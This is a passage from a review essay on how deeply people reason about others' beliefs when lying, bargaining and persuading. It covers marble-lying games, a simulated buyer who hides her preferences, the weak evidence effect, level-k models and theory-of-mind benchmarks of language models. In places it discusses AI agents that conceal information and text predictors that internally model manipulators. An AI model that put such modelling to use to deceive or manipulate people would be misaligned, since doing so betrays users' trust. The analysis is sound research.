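The first experiment doesn't show whose beliefs matter, because a sender might choose a number that seems plausible to herself without considering the receiver. In the second experiment, with 258 people, the receiver could see only part of the box through a window, while the sender could see both the whole box and what the window showed. If the whole box was 20% red and the window showed 80% red, a sender who thought about the receiver could get away with a bigger lie. Senders did adjust their lies in this way. The receiver's view explained about 12% of the variation in the lies, compared with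 about 0.3% for the sender's own view.

This is the most direct evidence in the section that people fit their lies to someone else's beliefs. Players also had little chance to learn by trial and error, because after the practice rounds nobody told them whether the opponent had accepted a particular report. Every fifth round they saw running totals but nothing more, and their scores barely improved.

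But the comparison is between patterns predicted by different models, and the alternatives to the nested model are weak. A sender could ask what number would look normal to someone looking through that window, then say something slightly higher. She attributes a belief to the receiver but doesn't consider how the receiver reasons about her. A receiver could follow the rule "be suspicious of claims that benefit the speaker". These two habits would produce at least the direction of every result above. Oey and colleagues conclude that both senders and receivers are at least level-2 reasoners, though they say their data can't set an upper limit. On a generous reading, the sender with the window would count as level 2, since she has some idea of what receivers will believe, but she doesn't reason back and forth between her perspective and theirs. Oey and colleagues also note that averages over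 many people can fit a model that no individual follows, and that switching roles may have prompted players to think about the other side.

Studies of children suggest that theory of mind helps people to lie. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reports that children who lie better also do better on stories that require theory of mind. That could be only because both skills improve with age or intelligence, but *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites an experiment in which children began to deceive after researchers taught them theory-of-mind skills.

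### Bargaining with a buyer who hides what she wants

A bargainer often has to hide a preference, which she can do without saying anything false. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* simulates a buyer whose first choice affects the price she later pays. An apple and an orange lie at the ends of two separate corridors. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then prices each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

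Suppose the apple is worth $a$ to the buyer and is $d$ steps away. Choosing it gives her $a - d$, and choosing the orange gives her $(10 - a) - (10 - d) = d - a$. A level-0 buyer, who ignores the seller, therefore takes the apple when $a$ is greater than $d$. A level-1 seller who sees her walk eight steps to the apple can infer that she values it at 8 or more, and prices it just below 8.

A level-2 buyer anticipates this. In a simplified case where no one's choices are random, the orange is worth 10 to the buyer and the apple is worth nothing. The apple is one step away and the orange is nine steps away.

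- If she walks to the orange, she gains $10 - 9 = 1$. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges 9, so she gains 1 more when she buys it. Her total is 2.
- If she eats the apple, she loses 1. The seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1 to her. Given that belief, the seller's most profitable price for the orange is 4.75. She buys it and gains 5.25, for a total of 4.25.

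So she eats a fruit she doesn't want in order to get a cheaper orange. In the full simulation, the level-2 buyer takes the apple whatever she prefers when it is very close. When it is seven steps away, she is more likely than not to choose it only if it is worth at least about 7.5 to her, instead of 7. Her only aim is the best total payoff, and she deceives without being programmed to because she also has a model of how the seller draws conclusions.

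A level-3 seller knows about the trick, and so learns nothing from seeing a buyer take a fruit that is one step away. In the simplified case, the seller would charge 5 for each fruit. The buyer's total from eating the apple is then $-1 + 5 = 4$, still twice what she would get by honestly walking to the orange. So she still takes the apple, even though it no longer fools the seller. The level-4 buyer in the full simulation likewise has to behave much as the level-2 buyer does, because a suspicious seller would overcharge her for any preference she revealed.

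The paper measures these changes with information theory. The level-2 buyer's first choice has lower mutual information with her preferences than the level-0 buyer's does, which means it reveals less about them. The sceptical seller also changes its beliefs less after seeing that choice. These measures make "deception" and "scepticism" precise without referring to feelings. They also show how wrong a predictor could be if it treated a strategic buyer as naive, because it would keep inferring preferences she doesn't have.

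The study has no human data, so it can't show whether a nested model fits real bargainers better than a simpler one. The simplest rival would be a buyer who has learned from many purchases that looking keen raises the price. She would behave like the level-2 buyer in familiar shops but do worse in a shop where the rules had changed. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* concedes that systems can learn to hide information without an explicit model of their opponent, and gives Cicero as one example. Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. The paper also notes that Cicero combined a language model with explicit planning, somewhat like that of the paper's own agents, and that Cicero's designers barred it from lying. Cicero therefore shows that software could negotiate in ordinary language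 and withhold information, but not that doing so required beliefs nested several deep.

A bargainer can also resist a trick without understanding it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who face opponents that reason more deeply than they do. One test was a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The shallower player checks whether the opponent's behaviour matches any type of opponent it can imagine. If it doesn't, the player stops relying on its model and defends itself, for example by refusing offers it would normally accept. This reduced exploitation and led to fairer splits. For prediction, this means a wary reply such as "I don't like this, I'm out" may come from someone who can't say what the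 other side is up to.

Too much suspicion is also harmful. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that honest partners were trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. A predictor that always assumed a deep strategy would make a similar mistake by interpreting an honest seller's messages as deceptive.

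### Why a weak argument can backfire

A nested model of persuasion predicts that evidence for a claim can make people believe the claim less. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, jurors may become more inclined to think that the defendant is innocent. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) explains that jurors assume a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it, so a weak witness suggests to them that there is nothing better.

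Their model belongs to the rational speech act family, which treats a listener as someone who works backwards from what a speaker chose to say. It starts with a literal listener $L_0$, who updates on what an utterance $u$ says about the state of the world $w$ and ignores the speaker's motives:

$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is true in } w]\; P(w).$$

A speaker who wants the listener to believe $w^*$ then chooses between utterances according to how informative and how persuasive each would be to that literal listener:

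$$S(u \mid w, w^*) \propto \exp\big\{\alpha\,[\ln L_0(w \mid u) + \beta \ln L_0(w^* \mid u)]\big\}.$$

The number $\alpha$ works like $\lambda$ in Gmytrasiewicz's formula for messages, and $\beta$ measures how much she cares about persuading. Finally, a pragmatic listener $L_1$ hears the utterance and asks in which states of the world such a speaker would have chosen it:

$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto S(u \mid w, w^*)\; P(w).$$

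Barnett and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long, average more than five inches. One contestant profits if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and each can show one stick. The contestants can't lie about a stick, and every stick is equally informative about the set, so the first term in the speaker's formula is the same for every stick and drops out. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the chance of showing a stick is proportional to $L_0(\text{longer} \mid u)^\beta$.

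A smaller version has three sticks, each equally likely to be 1, 4, 6 or 9 inches long. Before seeing any of them, the judge sees a 50% chance that their average length is above five inches. The contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick.

1. A literal judge treats it as a stick picked at random. For 10 of the 16 possible pairs of remaining sticks, the average is above five inches, so the judge's belief rises to 62.5%.
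2. Now suppose the judge expects the contestant to show her longest stick. None of the sticks can then be 9 inches. There are 19 ways to draw three sticks in which the longest is 6 inches, and in only 4 of them is the average above five inches. The judge's belief falls to 21%.
3. If the judge thinks the contestant leans towards longer sticks without always choosing the longest, with $\beta = 2$, the result is 47%. The stick is then slightly worse than no evidence.

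The same stick can raise or lower the judge's belief, depending on what the judge assumes about the person who showed it. A 9-inch stick is good evidence in either case, though slightly weaker when a motivated contestant shows it (76% instead of 81%).

In the experiment, 723 people first said which stick they thought a contestant would show from a given set. They then took the judge's role and rated their belief in the contestant's side from 0 to 100. Two thirds had expected the contestant to lead with the strongest stick. After seeing a weak stick, their average belief fell to 34.7, well below the neutral 50. The others averaged 50.1, so weak evidence did not backfire for them. This link between what people expect of a speaker and how they react to her is the result that most favours a nested model.

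The models are much closer in overall fit. The main rival is anchor-and-adjust, a family of models without a speaker. In these models, a person compares each piece of evidence with a reference point and raises or lowers their belief. If the reference point is high, weak evidence falls short of it and lowers belief. The table reports fit as log-likelihood (higher is better) and WAIC (lower is better), which penalises flexible models.

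| Model | Log-likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-and-adjust, neutral reference point | −28.1 | 57.7 |
| Anchor-and-adjust, reference point fitted to the data | 8.2 | −13.3 |
| Nested model, the same for everyone | 8.1 | −13.3 |
| Nested model, depending on what each person expected of the speaker | 12.0 | −16.4 |

When both models treat everyone alike, the nested model ties with the best rival. It does better only when it also uses people's answers from the first part of the experiment, which the rival was not given. Its lead is then about 3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 9, though the difference between the scores can be more certain than either score because the models are predicting the same answers. An anchor-and-adjust model with a higher reference point for people who expect strong evidence might do just as well, and Barnett and colleagues say that such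 a model would be compatible with their account. But we would still need to explain why expectations about a speaker should raise the reference point, and the obvious explanation is that people are thinking about what the speaker would do.

The effects of ordinary arguments have further explanations that don't require nested models. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* describes the effect with statements about public policy. People given weak supporting evidence thought a good outcome was less likely than people given none, although they judged the same evidence supportive when they saw it alone. Some psychologists explain such results without referring to a speaker, by saying that mentioning one weak cause distracts people from better ones. *The paradox of argument strength* reports that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made the whole case less persuasive, on topics such as building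 a railway and having a full health check. A reader who simply averages the arguments would react this way without wondering why anyone included the weak ones. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could tell readers that a computer had picked the arguments at random. A reader who is thinking about the speaker should then stop marking the case down, while a reader who averages should still do so.

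### From small games to open text

A player in these games chooses between two fruits, five sticks or eleven possible reports, and the researcher knows every option. This matters most for the weak evidence effect, because a listener can infer something from the absence of better evidence only by knowing what better evidence was possible. A car advert comes with no such list, but "New tyres, radio works" is a bad sign to someone who knows that proud owners usually mention the service history. A system that predicts text could also learn this pattern, since adverts that praise the radio may seldom go on to mention a full service history.

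The experimenters also told players what everyone stood to gain, whereas readers of ordinary text often have to guess. That guess can matter more than the reasoning that follows it. When the owner says "The gearbox was replaced last year", it is a selling point, but from the owner's brother it may be a warning. A nested model that assumes the wrong motive would do worse than a simple rule about gearboxes.

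A good fit in a small game doesn't rule out other models. In the marble game, the share of red marbles and the sender's payoff had roughly additive effects on the average lie, so a formula that adds a term for each would describe the six averages fairly well without modelling anyone's mind. The nested model's advantage is that it gave a reason to expect these effects, and the same reasoning covered the experiment with the window. The simple formula has no term for what the receiver can see, so someone would have to add one after looking at the results.

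This advantage matters most in unfamiliar cases. A rule about tyres and service histories is useless for an advert for a second-hand telescope, while the principle that sellers mention their best points first still works. But applying that principle only requires assuming that the seller wants to sell and has some idea of what buyers care about, not a long chain of beliefs about beliefs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that predicting strategic text takes a model of motivated speakers and of what they think their readers know, but much weaker evidence that it takes the full recursive calculation.

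The participants in the experiments also had little experience of the game. A student who had never played it had to reason about the opponent or guess, whereas a language model may be able to rely on similar exchanges in its training data.

The experiment with the window suggests a test that keeps the seller's situation the same and changes only what she thinks the customer knows. For example, just before she writes, the customer could mention that he lives opposite and can see her drive. A seller who is thinking about what he will believe should then be less willing to invent a visitor at five, and a predictor that models her should lower the probability of that sentence. A predictor that relies on how sellers usually talk should leave the probability unchanged, unless its data included many customers who lived across the road.

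## The case that one or two levels are enough

The marble and stick games show that people think about other minds when they lie and when they judge evidence, but not how many steps of this reasoning they take. One view is that people usually stop after one or two, so a system that predicts ordinary text needs only a shallow model of its authors. On this view, nested models are useful, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the lowest levels. The main evidence comes from number games, where a single choice can indicate how many steps of reasoning a player has taken.

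### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone picked 100, two-thirds of the average would be 67, so nobody should guess higher than that. If all the players see this, nobody should guess above 44, then above 30, and so on down to zero, which is the only equilibrium.

In a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player who picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The economist Rosemarie Nagel used this game in 1995 to study how deeply people reason. *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) sorted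 the players of three-option games into five types, according to how they modelled other players. The data ruled out a type with fully rational expectations about the others.

In the plain level-k model, thinking harder can make a player's predictions worse. A level-5 player guesses 6.6, which is far too low for most groups. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, avoid this by having each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with a mean level of $\mu$:

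$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

Each level's share is $\mu/k$ times the share of the level below, so high levels soon become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by pointing out that every further step takes more working memory. A player at level $k$ knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but thinks that nobody else reasons as deeply as she does. She therefore believes that the share at each lower level $h$ is

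$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}.$$

With a mean level of 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups and rescales their shares to 40% and 60%. She expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player also considers level-2 players, expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

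| Level | Share of players (mean level 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

If people played as in the last column, the average guess would be about 33.5 and the winning number about 22.3. Players in the cognitive hierarchy get closer to that number with each level, but by smaller and smaller steps. Level-k players reach it at level 2 and guess too low at higher levels. Camerer and colleagues note that in their model a player who is already deep gains nothing by thinking harder, because almost no players are left to outthink.

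### What players do

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) report in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* that nobody in Nagel's experiment guessed the equilibrium at first. When the target was two-thirds of the average, guesses bunched around 33.3 and 22.2, and when Nagel changed the target, the bunches moved as level-k reasoning predicts. If the same group plays repeatedly, its average guess falls towards zero.

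But a player could also arrive at 22.2 without imagining a level-1 opponent, by ruling out every number above 67, assuming that guesses are spread evenly over the rest, and taking two-thirds of the new midpoint. Collins similarly warns in *Level-k thinking* that a match between the theory and the data doesn't show how people are thinking.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed 16 two-player games to separate such explanations. Each player has a target and a range of permitted guesses, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times their partner's guess. Suppose your range is 100 to 500 and your target is 0.7, while your partner's range is 300 to 900 and their target is 1.3. At level 1, you expect your partner's guess to average 600, so you guess 420. At level 2, you expect your partner to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the midpoint of your range, so you guess 273. A level-3 player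 would guess 382, and the equilibrium guess is 210. The ranges and targets change from game to game, so a player who follows the same rule throughout makes a distinctive series of guesses.

Of the 88 people who played, 43 matched one rule almost exactly in at least seven games, although each game allowed hundreds of guesses. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford then statistically analysed everyone's guesses, along with the information most players had looked up before guessing. They classified 29 people as level 1, 14 as level 2, one as level 3 and ten as playing the equilibrium. One more seemed to know how the others would actually play, and 33 fitted no rule reliably. Levels 1 and 2 therefore account for most of the players whose reasoning could be identified, but slightly less than half of all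 players.

These results favour level-k over the cognitive hierarchy, because their level-2 players respond only to level 1. Stahl and Wilson had almost completely rejected this kind of level-2 player in favour of a "Worldly" type, who responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Costa-Gomes and Crawford, who recount this rejection, suspect that it was a mistake. Camerer and colleagues say that level-k and the cognitive hierarchy fit the data about equally well, so the choice between them matters less here than the low levels estimated under both.

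Camerer and colleagues estimated the mean level in 24 samples of people playing guessing games like Nagel's. The median estimate was 1.3 and the average 1.6. In 60 games of other kinds the median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The guessing-game results varied widely between groups:

| Group | Average guess | Estimated mean level |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
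| German students | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Some people don't consider the other player's reasoning at all. In one game that Camerer and colleagues analyse, the first player has an option that pays best whatever the second player does, and 92% choose it. The second player can work out the best reply just by noticing this. But 36% of second players choose the other reply, which would be better only against someone choosing at random.

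Shallow reasoning can also produce results that look sophisticated. In a market-entry game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The number who enter comes close to the market's capacity, even on the first attempt and without communication. The cognitive hierarchy model reproduces this pattern with a mean level of only about 0.7, so good coordination is poor evidence of deep reasoning. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of this research, reports that both kinds of shallow model often predict people's first choices better than equilibrium does.

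The estimate is lower still for signalling games, which are closer to reading and writing messages because one player's choice can reveal what that player knows, much as a seller's message can. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the mean level in these games was below 1. They suggest that working out what a choice reveals takes up working memory, which would leave less for further steps. If that is right, people who exchange messages may reason less deeply than people who guess numbers, but the evidence is weak because the data are unpublished.

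### How many nested beliefs people can follow

A player's choice in a game shows how many levels of reasoning she used, but she may have been capable of more. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* describes a common explanation of shallow play, that people find long chains of "I think that you think" too difficult. But a player may also stop because she expects the others to stop. In the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, someone who could reason all the way to zero should still guess 22 if everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 33.

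Psychologists have tested ability more directly by having people read stories about several characters and answer questions about nested beliefs, such as whether Henry knew that Sam believed he knew where the Post Office was. The standard early study is by Kinderman and colleagues (1998). Studies usually find that performance declines as the nesting deepens, according to a summary by You and colleagues.

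O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, reported much greater ability. Their participants could follow at least seven levels of nesting, whether they read descriptions of mental states or watched social interactions. Watching may have been easier than reading. O'Grady and colleagues argue that we should expect this ability in an extremely social species. If they are right, long verbal questions underestimate what people can follow in everyday life, and perhaps what they can use to deceive someone.

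Wilson and colleagues (2023) challenged the evidence for such depth. They showed that people can answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain. Suppose the two possible answers are "Ann thinks Ben knows that Carol wants tea" and "Ann thinks Ben knows that Carol wants coffee." A reader who remembers only that Carol wants tea will choose correctly without thinking about Ann or Ben. When the tasks were revised to provide a stricter test, accuracy at the fifth level was 17%, compared with 80% on the original tasks. Modest payments for good answers made no difference. In a small pilot, You and colleagues found a similar gap, with people answering 41.7% of fourth-order questions correctly when there were shortcuts and 6.7% when there were none.

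*What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a commentary on Robin Dunbar's claim that human social skill depends on higher levels of recursion, calls the evidence for that claim weak. The results from the revised tasks are more convincing because they explain how people could do well on the earlier questions without much recursion. But they don't prove that people can't reason at higher levels. In a second study by Wilson and colleagues, large bonuses, unlimited time and help with a strategy raised accuracy at the fifth level from 15% to 45%. Reasoning at these levels seems to take effort that most people don't make without a good reason.

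### What a predictor of ordinary text would need

If authors rarely go beyond level 2, a predictor gains little from representing deeper levels. In the guessing game, for example, a mean level of 1.5 puts about 81% of players at levels 0 to 2. A predictor that treated everyone above level 2 as a level-2 player would misjudge the other 19%, but their guesses would be off by only three or four points each. It would predict an average guess of 34.1 instead of 33.5.

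A predictor also doesn't need to learn a new mixture of levels for every situation. Camerer and colleagues estimated the mean level from some sets of games and used it to predict another set. The predictions were only a little worse than when they fitted the mean level to that set directly. This suggests that a rough estimate of how many writers reason at each level could carry over from car adverts to job applications, as long as the predictor knew what each writer wanted.

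The car seller and fruit market examples also support this view, since levels above 2 mattered little in either. On this view, a predictor of typical human text needs to represent authors at levels 0, 1 and 2, and perhaps a few at level 3. Those authors are not necessarily harmless. The seller who invents a rival is a manipulator, so a predictor that represents her well contains at least a shallow model of manipulation.

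### Where the average may mislead

Professional text could involve deeper reasoning than quick choices in a laboratory. Players in these experiments usually decide quickly in an unfamiliar game, whereas a lawyer's letter or a fundraising appeal may go through ten drafts and several readers. Time, practice and rewards all seem to increase depth, as the bonuses did in the story tasks. In one guessing game, the estimated mean level roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4, though only 14 people played for the higher amount. Asking players what they think others will do sometimes raises their level too, and a colleague who asks how readers will take a draft may have the same effect.

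Polished text can seem to reflect deeper reasoning than its writer did. Groups that play the guessing game repeatedly end up guessing close to zero, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford warn that even unsophisticated learning can lead players to an equilibrium. Someone who sends thousands of fraudulent emails can likewise keep the sentences that work and drop the rest. The resulting email may answer every objection even though nobody worked out what the reader would think. Predicting such emails would require learning what has worked on readers, rather than modelling a writer who reasons at level 4.

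Another weakness is that the levels mean nothing until someone defines level 0. In the guessing game, a random number from 0 to 100 is a reasonable starting point, but if thoughtless players tended to pick numbers around 33, a guess of 22 would be level 1 instead of level 2. Text has no equivalent of picking at random. Costa-Gomes and Crawford note that informal work on deception starts from truthfulness or credulity, as the car seller example did. But on a site where every advert says "immaculate condition", a new seller may copy the phrase without meaning to inform or deceive anyone. Counting her as a level-2 liar would overestimate her depth, and readers who know the convention would not be fooled. Anyone applying these models to text has to define level 0 separately for adverts, diplomatic letters and online dating profiles.

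Even among number games, small details can change the measured depth of reasoning. When players had to guess 1.1 or 1.3 times the average on a scale from 100 to 200, their guesses averaged about 150 and the estimated mean level was close to zero. Camerer and colleagues say that players seemed to have trouble realising that they should pick very large numbers. In three of Stahl and Wilson's games, the cognitive hierarchy model fits badly because many people chose an option that no number of reasoning steps would lead to. A mean level of 1.5 is therefore a useful first guess for a new setting, but the actual level can differ.

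The most important objection for safety is that we can't infer much about the most skilled manipulators from an average. Even with a mean level of 1.5, the Poisson distribution puts almost 7% of players at level 4 or above, which would be a great many authors in a large collection of text. But that figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which can be far from the truth, as it was for the game theorists. Their estimated mean level of 3.7 comes from their average guess, and a model with that mean predicts that the most common guess will be 16, but their most common guess was 0. Some of them probably recognised the game and gave the textbook answer, so we can't treat the 3.7 as a count of the steps they took.

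Skilled manipulators may not reason deeply either. To win the guessing game, a player has to judge how deeply the others reason, and anyone who goes much deeper than that loses. A fraudster who writes to trusting people does best with a simple lie. Depth should matter more to someone trying to fool a suspicious reader, such as a fraud investigator or the lawyers on the other side of a merger. These cases may be so rare that a shallow predictor could fail on them and still score well on average, but they include some of the most damaging manipulation.

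### Evidence from real frauds and negotiations

To decide between these views, researchers would need real messages and independent evidence of what the writers were thinking. Investigators sometimes seize the scripts, drafts and private chats of fraud gangs, and negotiators often write briefing notes before meetings. A note that reads "they think we're bluffing about the strike, so send the ballot results first" records a belief about a belief before the message goes out.

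Researchers could build predictors that model an author's reasoning only up to level 1, 2, 3 or 4 and test them on new messages. If two levels are enough, predictions should stop improving at level 2, even for experienced writers. If critics of that view are right, predictions should keep improving beyond level 2 for carefully drafted messages to suspicious readers. Researchers would have to report results for large frauds separately, because good predictions for thousands of small, simple frauds could hide poor predictions for the few that cost the most.

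The timing of changes to a fraudster's script could help separate reasoning from trial and error. Suppose a bank warns its customers that fraudsters are pretending to be its security team. A fraudster who thinks about what customers now believe might write "You'll have seen our warning about fake messages" on the same day. One who learns only from results would keep the old script until it stopped working. Researchers would need dated messages from before and after the warning, and would have to check that the first gang to change its script hadn't copied the new line from someone else.

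## The case that text patterns are enough, and what tests of language models show

If fraudsters can arrive at persuasive emails by trial and error, predicting those emails may not take much reasoning about people either. Ransom notes, cover letters, fundraising appeals and car adverts all follow conventions. A system trained on enough of them can learn which sentence usually comes next without representing anyone's beliefs, even though the writers may well have thought about their readers. On this view, the system only needs to learn that people selling a car write "Another buyer is coming at five" and that "Then sell it to him" is a common reply.

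### Reading behaviour and reading minds

Psychologists have had the same argument about chimpanzees. In experiments published around 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for food that a dominant rival couldn't see, and many researchers concluded that chimpanzees understand what others see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the animals could instead be following a rule about behaviour, such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal has been facing it".

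Their argument applies well beyond that experiment. A chimpanzee can't perceive a rival's mental state directly, so it has to infer that state from cues such as where the rival is looking. But for any cue that reveals what the rival has seen, the chimpanzee could instead use a rule that predicts the rival's behavior directly from the cue. Both methods give the same predictions, so an experiment with familiar cues can't show which one the animal uses.

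Cecilia Heyes suggested a way round this in 1998. A chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, with rims of different colours, and then watch people wearing them. Because it would never have seen how anyone behaves in these goggles, it could work out what the wearer sees only from its own experience. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related experiment with barriers instead of goggles. Apes that had learned a barrier was opaque expected a person behind it to miss what happened on the other side and to search in the wrong place, while apes that had seen through a similar-looking barrier did not.

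A text predictor is in a similar position to the chimpanzee, with only words as cues. Words that reveal a seller's intention can also predict her next words directly, so good predictions of familiar text don't show that the predictor represents her intention.

An older argument, by the psychologist Andrew Whiten, favours representing mental states because doing so can simplify a learner's task. If ten different signs show that a customer is suspicious, and suspicion changes what the seller writes in ten ways, separate rules linking each sign to each effect would need 100 links. A learner that combines the signs into one variable needs 20, ten in and ten out. A network with limited capacity may therefore do better with something like a variable for suspicion. A sceptic can still call it "the kind of exchange in which sellers offer proof" and deny that it has anything to do with minds. For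 safety, the variable's name matters less than whether it works in situations unlike those in the training text.

### When buyers can check

In the car seller example, half the sellers lied whenever it suited them, 30% really had another buyer, and 65% claimed to have one. A predictor that knows only the sellers' motives can't do better on average than one that has counted adverts and gives the claim a probability of 0.65.

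Now suppose the website starts showing buyers each seller's bookings. A false claim would be caught at once, so only the 30% of sellers with a real rival still make it. We can measure each predictor's expected loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. For a rule that still predicts 0.65, the loss is

$$-0.3 \ln 0.65 - 0.7 \ln 0.35 \approx 0.86.$$

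A predictor that knows why sellers lie, and how many have a rival, would lower its probability to 0.3 before seeing a single advert from the new system. Its loss is

$$-0.3 \ln 0.3 - 0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx 0.61.$$

But a predictor could soon learn the new frequency from the new system's text too. One that started from an even guess and counted claims in ten of the new adverts would on average lose only about 0.04 nats more than one that knew the true rate. Even a rule that only detected that the site had changed, and then predicted 50%, would limit its loss to 0.69 nats. So in this example, the model of motives has a large advantage only over a rule that confidently applies the old frequency to the new system, and that advantage doesn't last long.

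A large collection of text covers a great many situations, which strengthens the reply. But twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the buyer can check, whether the two have met and whether the seller is in a hurry, make about a million combinations, and no one could collect ten adverts for each. A pattern learner could add up the usual effect of each feature, but this would go wrong where features interact. For example, a buyer's ability to check bookings puts off a seller with no rival but makes no difference to one who has a rival. Someone who understands the motive can work out this interaction without seeing examples of every combination.

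An experimenter could adapt Heyes's goggles test to predictors by inventing a convention that appears nowhere in the training text, such as a green border on adverts whose sellers have shared their calendars with buyers. If the predictor then gave false claims a lower probability inside a green border, it could not have learned to do so by counting how often such claims appeared there. It might still have learned a general rule that people make fewer false claims when others can check. That rule is about behaviour, but it is abstract enough to give many of the same predictions as a model of motives.

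### Nested questions with shallow answers

Most tests of language models are simpler and check whether a model can say what a character believes. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes an influential study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote stories and statements with up to six levels of nesting and found that GPT-4 performed about as well as adults overall and better than adults at the sixth level.

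These results look like strong evidence for nested models, but questions that mention many minds can have a low effective order, the measure that You and colleagues devised. A story with three events shows how to work it out:

1. Amy, Ben and Carol all watch someone put a cake in the fridge.
2. Carol leaves. Amy and Ben watch someone move the cake to the cupboard.
3. Ben leaves. Amy watches someone move it to the oven.

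We can answer "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" by adding one name at a time. Amy thinks the cake is in the oven, because of event 3. She thinks Ben thinks it is in the cupboard, because of event 2. She thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge, because of event 1. Each belief depends on a different event, so the effective order is three.

In general, for a question that names $k$ people, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief described by the first $j$ names. The effective order is the number of different events in the list:

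$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k.$$

The audit by You and colleagues that found so few true fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM also covered ToMi and ExploreToM, two other widely used tests. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6% of those in ExploreToM had a chain in which every part depended on a different event. In just over half of the Hi-ToM questions that failed the audit, an added character had seen the same event as the others. In a third, someone had left the room but nothing relevant had happened while they were away. In the rest, a claim or an explicit statement in the story settled several beliefs at once.

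Hi-ToM has another shortcut. For 85% of its fourth-order questions, the right answer matches either the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location. A model that ignored most of the names in the question could often be right.

The audit also weakens the result from Street and colleagues. Their levels count the person answering, so a sixth-level statement contains fewer than six nested beliefs. None of the 70 statements had an effective order above three, and the average at the top level was two. For ten of the 21 true statements with at least three nested mental states, the story stated the nested thought outright. A language model labelled the events for this part of the audit, so some labels may be wrong. Still, GPT-4's success at the sixth level shows that it could follow long sentences about minds but doesn't establish that it kept six perspectives apart.

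### What happens without the shortcuts

You and colleagues then wrote a new test, HopToM, with 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their stated order. Four recent models answered without extended thinking, the step-by-step working that many models can do before they reply. Twenty people answered a small selection without being able to reread the stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

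| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People, from memory | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The slight rise at fifth order for two of the models may come from another shortcut. In these stories the deepest belief always depends on one of the earliest events, as in the cake example, so a model that names an early location is more likely to be right.

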